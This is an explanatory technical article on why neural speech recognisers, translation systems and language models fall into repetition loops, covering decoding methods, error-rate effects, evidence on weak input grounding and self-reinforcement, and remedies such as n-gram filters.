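# Repetition loops in neural text generation on unfamiliar inputs, and their removal with n-gram filters

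## How sequence models write text, and what a decoding loop is

A decoding loop is a failure in which a neural network that generates text writes the same word or phrase many times in a row, with nothing in its input to support the repeats. The loop often stops only when the model reaches a fixed length limit. Speech recognisers, translation systems and large language models all sometimes produce such loops. One known trigger is an input that the model handles poorly, such as speech in a language very different from those in its training data. A simple remedy is to run a program on the finished text that finds repeated runs of words (n-grams) and deletes the extra copies.

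### Tokens, encoders and decoders

Sequence models turn one sequence, such as a stretch of sound or a German sentence, into another, usually text. They write in tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole short word or a piece of a longer one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, put the average English word at 1.3 tokens. An n-gram is any run of n consecutive tokens or words. The phrase "no no no" contains one trigram (a run of three) and two identical bigrams (runs of two).

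Many recognisers and translators have two halves. The encoder takes in the whole input and turns it into a list of vectors, one for each short slice of sound or each source token. The decoder then writes the output from left to right. At each step it takes the encoder's vectors and the tokens written so far, and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the decoder again. Engineers call such a decoder autoregressive, because its own output becomes part of its next input. For an input X and output tokens y₁ to yₙ:

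p(y₁, …, yₙ | X) = p(y₁ | X) · p(y₂ | y₁, X) · … · p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, X)

Every factor after the first depends on both the input and the text so far, and this second dependence makes loops possible. Writing stops when the system picks a special end token from the vocabulary or when the output reaches a length limit set by the operator. In a loop, the system keeps picking other tokens instead of the end token.

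Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI that appears in much of the research on loops, follows this plan. It processes audio in 30-second windows, and its encoder produces 1,500 vectors per window, one for every 20 milliseconds. OpenAI trained the second version on 680,000 hours of speech, mostly English, with 118,000 hours across 96 other languages. Large language models such as GPT and Claude have no separate encoder. Their input is the beginning of the text, which the decoder continues.

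### Choosing the next token

A decoding rule uses the model's probabilities to choose the next token. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the choice with a toy model that, after the words "So long and thanks for", gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". It is fast, but the text tends to be generic and repetitive. It is also deterministic, so an input that causes a loop once will cause it on every identical run.

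Beam search keeps several partial texts at once, typically five to ten in translation, and extends them all before discarding the least probable. This helps when the most probable first word has only improbable continuations. If one opening has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has 0.3, the pair scores 0.18. A less likely opening at 0.4 with a continuation at 0.9 scores 0.36, but greedy decoding would miss it because it always takes the most probable next word.

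Top-p sampling draws the next token at random from the most likely candidates. With p set to 0.9, the sampler adds up the probabilities, starting with the highest, until the total reaches at least 0.9. "All", "the" and "your" come to 0.92, so the sampler excludes "that" and rescales the other three probabilities to sum to 1 before drawing. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced the method as nucleus sampling, partly because always maximising probability produces repetitive text. The lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705* describe it as by far the most popular way to exclude unlikely tokens.

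When sampling, the system usually divides the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution.

### Why a CTC model cannot loop without end

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) does not use an autoregressive decoder. The model splits the audio into short frames and labels each one with either a character (in some systems a longer token) or a special blank. A fixed rule then merges identical neighbouring labels and afterwards removes the blanks. When someone says "dinner", each sound can last several frames, so the raw labels might be d, i, i, n, blank, n, n, e, r, r. The rule reduces these to "dinner", and the blank prevents the two n's from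 being merged.

The output therefore cannot have more tokens than the audio has frames. *Self-Speculative Decoding for LLM-based ASR with CTC Encoder Drafts* (2026) writes this constraint as T ≥ U, where T is the number of input frames and U is the output length. Ten seconds of sound in 20-millisecond frames give at most 500 characters, however bad the recording. The model also cannot use its own output as input. CTC treats each frame's label as independent of all the other labels given the audio, and *FlexCTC* (2025) notes that models of this kind run without internal state or memory. A CTC model would repeat a phrase spuriously only if it misread the sound in the same way, frame after frame.

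*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compared the two designs on damaged audio. With 30% of the signal masked, Whisper-small inserted 51,797 words that were not in the transcripts, and 86% of these insertions belonged to loops, some of them hundreds of repeats long. Repetition made up less than 2% of the insertions from Wav2Vec2, a CTC model running without a language model. Its typical insertion was a garbled approximate spelling of the sounds. On ordinary audio, CTC models are less accurate than encoder-decoder models, and Jurafsky and Martin attribute this to the same independence assumption that protects CTC models from loops.

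### Loops, detached hallucinations and real repetition

Translation researchers call some repetitive output oscillatory hallucination. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) sorted the severely wrong translations that models produce on ordinary input into two types. A detached hallucination is fluent text unrelated to the source. One of their German-to-English models turned a sentence about stricter controls into text beginning "blood alone moves the wheel of history". An oscillatory hallucination is an inadequate translation that contains repeating n-grams. In their example, the source sentence is about the production of 30 million pizzas, but the English output uses "has been in the" three times and never mentions pizza.

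Oscillation in this sense is broader than a decoding loop, since that pizza sentence eventually ends. Later work on translation, including *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) and *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023), kept the two types.

Speech recognisers have the same two failures, hallucinations and loops. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) tested Whisper on 1,810 clips of silence, music and other sounds without speech, and three OpenAI versions of the model wrote text for every clip. Such invented text can read well, and a check for repeated phrases will miss it. In *HALAS* (2026), a collection of difficult recordings with transcripts from several modern recognisers, human annotators labelled the two failures separately. They found hallucinations in 21% to 44% of utterances, depending on the model, and loops in about 1%.

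People also repeat themselves, and a faithful transcript has to keep the repeats. A speaker may say "no no no", and many languages double a word to mark a plural or add emphasis. *CAST* (2026), a captioning system for television, therefore ignores any phrase that recurs fewer than six times in immediate succession. Translation allows a better check because the output can be compared with the source text. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) uses a test that flags an output only if its most frequent 4-gram occurs at least two more times than the most frequent 4-gram of the source, and the translation ranks among the worst 1% by an automatic quality score.

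Speech has no source text to compare against, so researchers have built clips with a known number of repeats. Across 1,440 such clips in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, the ratio of written repeats to true repeats had a 95th percentile of 1.00 for Whisper large-v3 and 18.3 for the faster "turbo" version. Two versions adapted to Malay reached 55.0 and 73.3. A high percentile can reveal only surplus repeats, not missing ones. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026) describes a similar test with 2 to 32 repeats per clip. Large-v3 returned nothing for the clips with 16 or 32 repeats, and when it did return a transcript, it wrote only a quarter of the true count. A CTC recogniser got the count right on the same audio. An autoregressive recogniser can therefore add repeats or drop them.

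### Word error rate, and what a loop does to it

The standard score for speech recognition is the word error rate, or WER. A program aligns the model's output with a correct transcript, using as few edits as possible, and counts the substitutions, insertions and deletions:

WER = 100% × (substitutions + insertions + deletions) / (words in the correct transcript)

The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation on characters. Evaluators prefer it for languages such as Chinese, which are written without spaces between words. Both scores can exceed 100%, because the number of insertions is unlimited while the denominator is fixed.

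Suppose the correct transcript has 12 words. The model gets the first 5 right and then writes one wrong word 100 times. Seven of those copies line up with the seven remaining words and count as substitutions, and the other 93 count as insertions. That makes 100 errors against 12 words, a WER of 833%. If the model had stopped after the fifth word, the WER would have been 58% (seven deletions), and an empty output would have scored 100%. Deleting the 99 surplus copies also lowers the WER to 58%, though it recovers none of the lost words.

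A few such outputs can greatly raise the average WER. If 98 of 100 utterances of this length have a WER of 10% and the other two loop as above, the mean is 26.5%. Dividing total errors by total words gives the same result because the transcripts are equally long.

The effect is much larger in real evaluations. *PARSA-Bench* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) tested audio-capable language models on 500 clips of Persian speech. An output counted as a loop if it was at least three times as long as the correct transcript and a single token made up at least 30% of the output. The results for the five open-weight models were as follows.

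| Model | Mean WER | Median WER | Outputs that loop | Share of mean WER from loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 36% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 232% | 100% | 0.6% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 420% | 100% | 2.0% | 47% |
| Gemma-3n-E2B | 586% | 64% | 11.6% | 82% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 889% | 50% | 13.4% | 86% |

Gemma-3n-E4B is the worst of the five by the mean and the second best by the median. For Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, one output in fifty accounts for nearly half of the mean. The rule for spotting loops probably missed some, because the Gemma-3n-E4B outputs it did not flag still averaged 145%. A median of 50% does not show that more than one output in eight is useless, so some researchers report the share of looping outputs separately, as in *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026).

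A WER above 100% is a reason to check a transcript for loops, but it does not prove there is one. In *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026) ran two commercial models on 19 sides of old interview cassettes and inspected all 12 transcripts that scored over 100%. Eight contained loops, all from Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a single passage recurring between 46 and 3,924 times. The other four were locally fluent and roughly on topic but matched the reference almost nowhere. The researchers did not check those four against the recordings, so they declined to call them hallucinations.

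Decoding settings can also inflate an error rate. In *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026), a study of speech recognition for people with a speech impairment, Whisper-small had a CER of 103.57% with a greedy decoder that could generate up to 200 tokens per utterance, though the utterances averaged only 2.4 seconds. The error fell by 26 points in a second run with beam search, a ban on repeated trigrams and a length limit that grew with the clip. Versions of the model adapted to this kind of speech improved by less than 5 points, since they had little looping to suppress. All three settings changed together, so the effect of each is unknown, but the results show how much a comparison between two models can depend on how often each one loops.

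### Where loops appear and what they cost

Loops also occur outside speech and translation. *VideoSTF* (2026) documents them in models that describe videos, including one description of a woman on a pavement that breaks down into repeating "a woman walking down the sidewalking". Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, also loop. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes numerical loops from statement loops, and reports that statement loops are much more common in reasoning models than in ordinary language models. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that looping was common at low temperature. Larger models looped less, but small models trained to imitate a larger one looped often, even when the larger one rarely did.

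Someone using the text may spend minutes correcting a single looped sentence, and whatever the speaker said after the loop began may be missing altogether. Loops also waste computation. The Persian clips in *PARSA-Bench* lasted about five seconds on average, enough for perhaps twenty words, and the models could write up to 8,192 tokens on each. The waste is larger in reasoning tasks. In *Know When to Stop* (2026), the small model Nemotron-4B either finished hard problems within 2,000 tokens and was right 88% of the time, or ran on for 10,000 to 25,000 tokens and was right 0.6% of the time. Some of those long answers may not be loops in the strict sense, since a model can also run on without repeating itself word for word.

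## How weak evidence from the input starts a loop

In most accounts, decoding loops start when the input gives the decoder little help in choosing the next token. Grounding is the degree to which the input, rather than the language patterns the model has learned, determines the output. When grounding is weak, the decoder must still choose a token, and the most likely one is often a word it has just produced.

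### From weak evidence to the first repeat

Bayes' rule separates the influence of the text so far from that of the input:

p(next word | text, input) ∝ p(next word | text) × p(input | next word, text)

The first factor measures how likely the word is as a continuation of the text alone. The second measures how well the word fits the input. A neural network that predicts words well has to behave roughly as if it multiplied these two numbers, though it does not do so explicitly.

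In an example from *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, a speaker with an Indian accent reads "boyd was not always popular with rank and file officers", and Whisper large-v3 transcribes it as "the 1st day of the 1st day of the 1st day of". Some invented numbers show how such text can arise. Suppose the decoder has written "the 1st day of the" and, from that text alone, assigns the next word a probability of 0.20 for "1st" and 0.02 for "battle". If the speaker clearly says "battle", the sound might be 100 times as probable under that word as under "1st". Multiplying each probability by how well the word fits the sound gives "battle" a score of 2.0 and "1st" a score of 0.20, so the decoder writes "battle". If noise covers the word, the sound fits both equally well, so "1st" scores ten times as high as "battle" and the decoder writes "1st" again.

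The text now ends in "the 1st" for the second time. The decoder continued this with "day of the" before, and if the input still contributes nothing, it is likely to do so again. A trained model also gives higher probability to words that have just appeared, because names and topics recur in ordinary text. The phrase's probability then rises each time it recurs, and this self-reinforcement helps to sustain the loop.

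The decoder could escape by choosing the end token. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* argues that Whisper is especially bad at this because it was trained to write fluent text and its vocabulary has no token for silence. Weak grounding can also lead to a detached hallucination instead of a loop.

### The masking experiment

The most direct test of this account is to remove part of the input and count the words the model adds. In April 2026, *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* did this with nine speech recognisers, replacing 10%, 20% or 30% of each recording with zeros spread over several chunks. It also tested noise, reverberation and inserted silence. One of its two test sets, Fair-Speech, contains about 26,500 recordings of people in the United States reading the same prompted sentences. The researchers classified each word the models inserted as part of a loop, a function word that completes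 a phrase, or other content.

The nine models differed in how they decode. They included Wav2Vec2, a CTC model, and three sizes of Whisper, whose decoder learned language patterns from speech transcripts. In Qwen3-ASR, Canary-Qwen and Granite-Speech, an encoder passes audio vectors to a large language model already trained on written text. All the autoregressive models used greedy decoding. The table gives the Fair-Speech results for six of them. I calculated the number of looped words from the other two columns.

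| Model | WER, intact audio | WER, 30% masked | Inserted words | Share in loops | Looped words, approx. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | 11.5% | 57.8% | 51,797 | 86% | 44,500 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.8% | 36.8% | 10,365 | 35% | 3,600 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 4.7% | 33.9% | 1,353 | 3% | 40 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 6.6% | 35.8% | 4,552 | 30% | 1,400 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 9.0% | 43.4% | 7,689 | 49–57% | 3,800–4,400 |
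| Granite-Speech-8B | 8.0% | 38.4% | 10,187 | 49–57% | 5,000–5,800 |

Wav2Vec2 had a WER of 58.9% on the masked audio, almost the same as Whisper-small, but under 2% of its insertions were loops. This difference at similar error rates is strong evidence that the decoder produces the loops. But an autoregressive decoder is not enough by itself to cause loops, since Qwen3-ASR has one and loops stayed below 4% of its insertions in every condition. The models ranked similarly when silence was inserted, with loops making up 57–60% of insertions for Whisper-small and 31–43% for Granite-Speech.

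Loops also appeared on intact audio. Across 511 recordings of Indian-accented English from the other test set, Common Voice, Whisper large-v3 inserted 495 words, 213 of them in loops. On the same recordings, Whisper-medium produced no looped words and Whisper-small produced three, so greater model size did not prevent loops here. The 95% confidence interval for large-v3's WER on this group is 9% to 44%, which suggests that a few very bad transcripts account for much of the error, and a single transcript could contain all 213 looped words.

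Removing more evidence raises the insertion rate for some groups of speakers and lowers it for others. When the researchers inserted silence equal to 75% of each recording's length, large-v3's insertion rate fell from 9.6% to 2.6% on Indian-accented speech but rose from 0.8% to 22.1% on speakers from England. These rates cover all insertions, including loops. They suggest that the details of a recording, and where the gap falls in it, affect whether a failure starts.

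### Does audio compression cause loops?

The researchers attribute the differences among the models with language-model decoders to audio compression. They class compression as low in Qwen3-ASR, medium in Canary-Qwen and high in Granite-Speech, and the share of loops rises in that order. This fits the account above, since an encoder that discards detail leaves the decoder with less evidence.

The evidence that compression contributes to looping is weaker than the evidence about the decoder. Compression, measured in vectors per second, hardly separates the models. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) reports 12.5 vectors per second for the "low" model, and *Granite-speech* (2025) reports 10 for the "high" one. Whisper-small looped the most, even though Whisper's decoder receives 50 per second.

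Granite-Speech compresses audio in an unusual way. Its Q-former, a small network between the encoder and the language model, condenses each block of 15 frames into three vectors. That step might lose details that the decoder needs when the audio is damaged. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the other differences between the models, including their encoders, language models and training data. The researchers name training data as a confound they could not fully remove.

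Granite-Speech's 2B and 8B models share an encoder, so they compress audio the same way. On the intact Indian-accented recordings, the 8B model inserted 111 looped words and the 2B model none. A single transcript could account for the whole difference, but the result still shows that compression alone does not determine whether a model loops.

The comparison also did not control for the output limit, which was 440 tokens for Whisper and 256 for the models with language-model decoders. A Whisper loop could therefore grow about 1.7 times as long. Dividing Whisper-small's total by 1.7 would still leave about 26,000 looped words, compared with about 40 for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. The limit also cannot explain the gap between Qwen3-ASR and Granite-Speech, which had the same limit.

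A better test would vary the compression within one model. *Voxtral* (2025) tested a speech model at 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 vectors per second. Recognition barely worsened down to 12.5, but at 6.25 the word error rate on French rose by more than one percentage point. *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026) found that a higher rate can lower performance. With Whisper's large-v2 encoder, going from 12.5 to 25 vectors per second cut the score on MMAU, a test of audio understanding, from 66.3 to 46.1. Neither experiment counted loops or used damaged audio, so the effect of compression on looping remains an open question.

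### Inside the decoder when grounding fails

Interpretability research examines a network's internal values, and sometimes changes them, to find out how it produces an output. Most of the relevant work concerns attention, which combines vectors from different positions in a weighted sum. Each layer of Whisper's decoder applies attention twice, once to the text written so far (self-attention) and once to the encoder's vectors (cross-attention). If loops start because the input stops guiding the decoder, changing cross-attention should stop them.

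Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Transcription* on Whisper large-v3, using 102 Japanese and English recordings that tended to cause loops. In each of the decoder's 32 layers, they replaced one component's output with the values it produced on clean audio, a method called activation patching. Replacing the cross-attention output in layer 23 stopped the loop in 76% of cases, and doing the same in layer 18 stopped another 13%. Changing just one of layer 18's 20 attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step, suppressed 78% of the repetition. Changing self-attention or the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, had no measurable effect.

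This is the best evidence that the link to the input causes loops, because the researchers intervened on it and the loops stopped. However, they measured whether repetition ended, and a transcript without a loop can still be wrong. The 102 recordings also came from a set chosen because it tends to cause loops, so the result does not show that the same components control every loop.

Glazer and colleagues also recorded the size of the attention outputs during a repeating sequence. In layer 18, the cross-attention output started high and then declined, while the self-attention output stayed high. They hypothesize that the drop in cross-attention, which connects the decoder to the audio, triggers the loop and that self-attention then sustains it. This would explain why changes to self-attention did not help. However, the recording alone cannot establish whether the drop caused the loop or the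 loop caused the drop.

In another experiment, they stopped Whisper's 32-layer encoder at different layers and passed the unfinished encodings of 400 English, Spanish and Chinese recordings to the decoder. With only the early layers, Whisper mostly wrote nothing or a punctuation mark. At layers 20 to 27, it sometimes began with the right words and went on with unrelated but grammatical text. For a recording that began "Yes, I need repose", the output from layer 26 was "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". Loops started at layer 27 and were most frequent at layer 30, where they affected about 60% of the samples. In an English sample that opens "They worry me terribly", the layer-30 output keeps repeating "They worry me". The last two layers gave correct transcripts.

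Loops appeared when the encoding was nearly complete, and detached text appeared when it was less complete. Loops may therefore be especially likely when the decoder has enough evidence to get the first few words right but too little to move on from them. However, the decoder never received such unfinished encodings in training, so their unfamiliarity may matter as much as their lack of information.

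The decoder also affects which failure occurs. Qwen2-Audio uses the same Whisper encoder with a large language model as its decoder. Given unfinished encodings, it mostly produced stock phrases, and "Kids are talking by the door" appeared for 390 of the 400 recordings. Glazer and colleagues suspect that the phrase comes from a collection of emotional speech in the training data.

In models of this kind, the audio vectors and the text compete for weight in the same self-attention step. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, measured these weights in a small recogniser. For ordinary words, text dominated in the early layers and audio gained weight in the deeper ones. For invented words, almost all the weight went to text in every layer. They then added cross-attention layers and timing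 information from a CTC module, and insertions fell from 3.69% to 0.74% of the reference words, while the share of correct words fell from 94.6% to 94.2%. Larger language models in the improved system made fewer errors overall but invented more words. The researchers did not report loops separately from other invented words.

### Similar failures in translation

The first studies of translation models seem to contradict this picture. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, estimated how much each source word and each earlier output word contributed to every new token. At each step t, the contributions add up to one:

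Σ R_t(source words) + Σ R_t(earlier output words) = 1

To obtain hallucinations, they added misspellings, odd capitals or an extra word to English sentences and kept the cases where the Chinese translation changed completely. The source's share was slightly higher in these translations than in normal ones, which would not be expected if the decoder hallucinated because it ignored the source.

In hallucinated outputs, most of the source's contribution came from a small part of it, often the beginning, and the pattern barely changed from one output token to the next, whereas a normal translation draws on different source words as it proceeds. Xu and colleagues measured this by comparing the contribution patterns of neighbouring stretches of output. The patterns were more alike in hallucinations, by 3.2 standard deviations for outputs with many surplus repeats and 2.2 for the other hallucinations.

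A decoder cannot use a constant signal from the input to track its progress, even if the signal is strong. Grounding can therefore fail without any fall in the input's total influence. This evidence does not show whether a constant signal causes loops or results from them, because a decoder that repeats a phrase will probably also use the source in the same way each time. The patching experiment on Whisper is more informative about cause because it directly changed the link to the input.

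Attention weights alone can also mislead. Xu and colleagues found that in hallucinations without repeats, the weights moved around more than in normal translations, but the contributions, under the more careful estimate, moved around less. This is a reason to be cautious about findings that rest on attention weights, including those for the small speech recogniser above.

Part of the problem may arise before the decoder runs. In *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022) trained an English-to-German model on about 4.5 million sentence pairs of standard translation data and tested it on talks, a different kind of text. They counted 652 of the 7,883 test sentences as hallucinated because the output shared almost nothing with the correct translation. For each layer, they trained a small network to predict the translated words from that layer's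 vectors. High accuracy means the vectors carry much of the information needed for translation.

The word embeddings, the vectors assigned to the source words before any encoder layer runs, gave an accuracy of 39.0% on all the test sentences and 28.6% on the hallucinated ones. The gap after the last encoder layer was similar, 43.4% against 31.5%, so most of the loss was already present at the embeddings. This fits the idea that models fail on words they have learned poorly. However, some gap was to be expected, because the hallucinated sentences were selected by how badly the model translated them.

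Removing cross-attention from a decoder layer nearly closed the accuracy gap between the hallucinated sentences and the full set, while removing self-attention left a larger gap. The researchers conclude that hallucination affects cross-attention most. In the last layer, removing cross-attention cut accuracy to about 5% on both groups, which left little room for a gap. The middle layers, where accuracy stayed near 20%, support the conclusion better. The study did not separate loops from detached hallucinations.

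### Training data as a second cause

Like unfamiliar input, faulty training data can weaken grounding, because a model can learn from it that a given input is a poor guide to the correct output. Raunak and colleagues tested this by adding different sets of wrong sentence pairs to a clean corpus of 160,000 German-English pairs and training a separate model on each enlarged corpus. Each set had 21,000 pairs, about 12% of the enlarged corpus.

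The researchers built four kinds of noise. In the first, 21 source sentences each appeared 1,000 times, every time with a different unrelated translation. In the second, 21 target sentences each appeared 1,000 times, every time as the translation of a different source. In the third, all the sources and targets were different. In the fourth, 21 wrong pairs each appeared 1,000 times. The table shows how many of the 21 test sentences led to each failure. A dash marks cases the researchers did not count.

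| Added noise | Loops, German to English | Loops, English to German | Detached, German to English | Detached, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source, different translations | 16 | 10 | – | – |
| Different sources, same translation | 1 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Different sources, different translations | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training on repeated source sentences with changing translations produced the loops. Given a German sentence about an unpleasant situation to avoid in future, the model trained this way wrote about the US and the world and used the phrase "has been in the past" twice. Training on repeated translations produced detached hallucinations, and all ten in the table were exact copies of a sentence from the training data. For the same German sentence, this model's output was about a football player's victory. The model whose training data included 21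 fixed wrong pairs memorised and reproduced them perfectly.

Raunak and colleagues suggest that pairing one source with many different translations makes the decoder unstable, but they leave a detailed study of the training process for later. A plausible explanation is that when a source has 1,000 unrelated translations, it doesn't help predict any particular word. The model then does best by giving each word its average probability across all the translations, which comes close to ignoring the input and relying on general patterns of English. When many different sources share one translation, the model learns to map them all to that sentence and may then produce it for new sources of the same kind.

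The looping sentences were familiar to the model, which had seen each of them 1,000 times. Loops can therefore start on common inputs if the training data pairs them with inconsistent outputs. A general quality test would miss the problem. On ordinary test sentences, the model trained on changing translations scored 34.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a correct translation, and the model trained without added noise scored 33.7.

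These results come from a small model and only 21 test sentences, and the researchers added the noise deliberately. They argue that automatically collecting translations from the web could create similar patterns, but they did not measure how often it does.

Speech data can also lack examples without speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* notes that most speech corpora consist of recordings cut to the stretches where someone speaks. A model trained on them sees almost no example whose correct transcript is empty, so it has little chance to learn when to write nothing. The study searched several corpora for clips that made a model repeat a token at least six times or write words where a detector found no speech. It kept 54.7% of the clips from AudioSet, which consists of uncut YouTube audio, but only 0.4% from GigaSpeech, whose audio comes largely from YouTube and podcasts but is cut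 to speech.

Models can also pass such faults on through distillation, a common method in which developers train a new model on the output of an older one. When Raunak and colleagues translated their clean corpus with the model that had seen repeated translations, their detector flagged 688 likely hallucinations, compared with 41 in the original corpus and 120 in the output of the model without added noise. Surplus repeats occurred in only 17 translations in the original corpus, 24 from the model trained on changing translations and 30 from the one trained on repeated translations. On this evidence, distillation spreads detached hallucinations more readily than loops.

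## Why a loop continues once it has begun

A weak or misleading input can start a loop, but the text the model has already written helps keep it going. Each copy of a phrase raises the probability of another copy, and common decoding rules can then remove every alternative. Researchers have studied this mainly in text-only language models.

### Each copy makes the next one more likely

Suppose a language model has read "I love" and gives the word "oranges" a small probability. If the text already contains the sentence "I love oranges" and then begins "I love" again, the probability of "oranges" usually goes up. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how far this self-reinforcement goes. (This is a different team from the one that studied hallucinated translations.)

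They repeated a sentence 100 times, fed the whole text to a model and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. The model had 750 million parameters, and they had trained it on more than 100 million words of Wikipedia. They used 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of tokens drawn at random. For each copy they calculated:

- the average probability of its tokens;
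- the share of tokens that were more probable than in the first occurrence of the sentence;
- the share of tokens that had become more probable and were also the model's top choice, so that greedy decoding would write them.

With one earlier copy in the text, more than 90% of the tokens were already more probable than in the first copy. All three measures rose with further copies until they levelled off. This happened even with random strings, so the sentence need not be meaningful. But the measures rose faster and reached higher levels for sentences that were more probable at the start. Greedy decoding and beam search favour probable sentences, so they tend to produce the text that self-reinforcement affects most.

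The researchers also examined a loop that the model had produced unaided, rather than one made by repeating a sentence by hand. The looping sentence gave the location of a lunar crater, and the probability of the word "located" rose in the same way. In *Penalty Decoding*, Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023) studied free writing more broadly, using GPT2-XL, a model from 2019. They counted an n-gram as reinforced if it recurred with a higher average probability than at its previous occurrence. Under greedy decoding, 44% of single tokens and 38% of 4-grams were reinforced. Under top-p sampling with p at 0.95, the figures were 18% and 1.7%.

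Zhu and colleagues conclude that sampling suppresses self-reinforcement, but their measure cannot quite show this because it divides by the total number of n-grams in the text. A method that seldom repeats anything will score low even if each repeat is more probable than the last.

Training experiments give better evidence that self-reinforcement sustains loops. Xu and colleagues trained their model further on artificially repeated sentences, pushing the probability of each token towards half its value in the previous copy. After this training, the probabilities fell as a sentence was repeated, and the share of repeated sentences in greedily decoded text dropped from 14.5% to 2.9%. Two older training methods cut that share to 7.4% and 5.2%, although the probability of another copy still rose with each repetition. A model can therefore loop less without losing self-reinforcement, presumably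 because it enters fewer loops.

### A theory in which only the last word matters

An earlier paper, *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (Fu, Lam and colleagues, 2020), explains repetition without self-reinforcement. It treats writing as a Markov chain, a process in which each word depends only on the word before it. The whole model is then a table B, where the entry Bᵢⱼ is the probability that word j follows word i. If the vocabulary has n words and a share ζ of the entries are above zero, each word has ζn possible successors on average.

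A loop is a path that leaves a word and comes back to it, and the loop repeats if the text takes the same path again. The probability of being back at word i after k steps is (Bᵏ)ᵢᵢ, a diagonal entry of B raised to the power k. About (ζn)ᵏ/n paths lead back, so a typical one has probability n(Bᵏ)ᵢᵢ/(ζn)ᵏ. Squaring that number gives the chance of taking the path twice. Fu and colleagues add up the squares over all paths, average over all words and sum over every length k. After they replace one term with a simpler upper bound, the result is the average repetition probability:

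R = Σₖ tr(B²ᵏ) / (ζn)ᵏ

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Despite its name, R can exceed one, so it works as an index of how prone a model is to repetition.

R rises when words have few possible successors. Greedy decoding allows each word only one, so the denominator is always 1 and the sum can be infinite. R also tends to be higher when many words lead to the same word. The theory measures this by a word's inflow, which is the sum of the probabilities of moving to it from every word. If four words are each followed by "the" half the time, they add 2.0 to its inflow. Text that leaves a high-inflow word is likely to return to it soon, which gives a loop a chance to form. Fu and colleagues attribute repetition to these words rather than to frequent words as such.

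Researchers tested the theory by joining pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens when the probability of the second word following the first was above a set threshold. In open-ended writing, the share of words that had also appeared shortly before was 59% with greedy decoding, 23% with top-p sampling and 18% with joined pairs.

The main objection, which Xu and colleagues raise, is that a Markov chain has no memory of earlier copies. If "oranges" depends only on "love", its probability must be the same in the hundredth copy as in the first, but the measurements show that it changes. Fu and colleagues extend their result to models whose probabilities change from step to step. However, their proof assumes that the changes are independent and average out to zero, whereas self-reinforcement steadily raises the probabilities of particular tokens. The theory may help explain why text returns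 to the same words, but it cannot explain why each return makes the next more likely.

### Repetitive training data or copying circuits

People rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. In the Wikipedia text that Xu and colleagues used, only 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before. The model is much more likely to repeat a sentence, and one explanation is that it learns from the ordinary repetition of words and phrases in its training data and exaggerates it.

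Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, used GPT-2 to test whether repetitive training text makes a model's output repetitive. They scored each training text by the share of its bigrams that duplicated another bigram in the same text. They sorted the texts in each of five datasets by this score, cut each dataset into six parts of equal length and trained a separate model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and the output had more than ten times as much repetition as the training text. Sorting by repetition may also have sorted the texts by subject or style, so this result alone does not prove that repetition in the training text was the cause.

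Their second experiment is stronger. During training on the full datasets, they randomly hid repeated n-grams from the model's attention so that it could not use them to predict later words. As a control, they hid an equal number of randomly chosen tokens. The table shows the share of repeated 4-grams in text that the models wrote with greedy decoding.

| Training method | Wikitext-103 | FreeLaw | OpenWebText2 |
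|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.6% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Random tokens hidden | 22.7% | 27.8% | 52.3% |
| Repeated n-grams hidden | 2.1% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Human text | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The gain came with a rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, from 22.0 to 28.3 on Wikitext-103. Repetition helps a model predict text. When the researchers hid earlier uses of a text's topic words from an ordinary GPT-2, it predicted later uses of those words less well. Hiding earlier uses of grammatical words made no difference.

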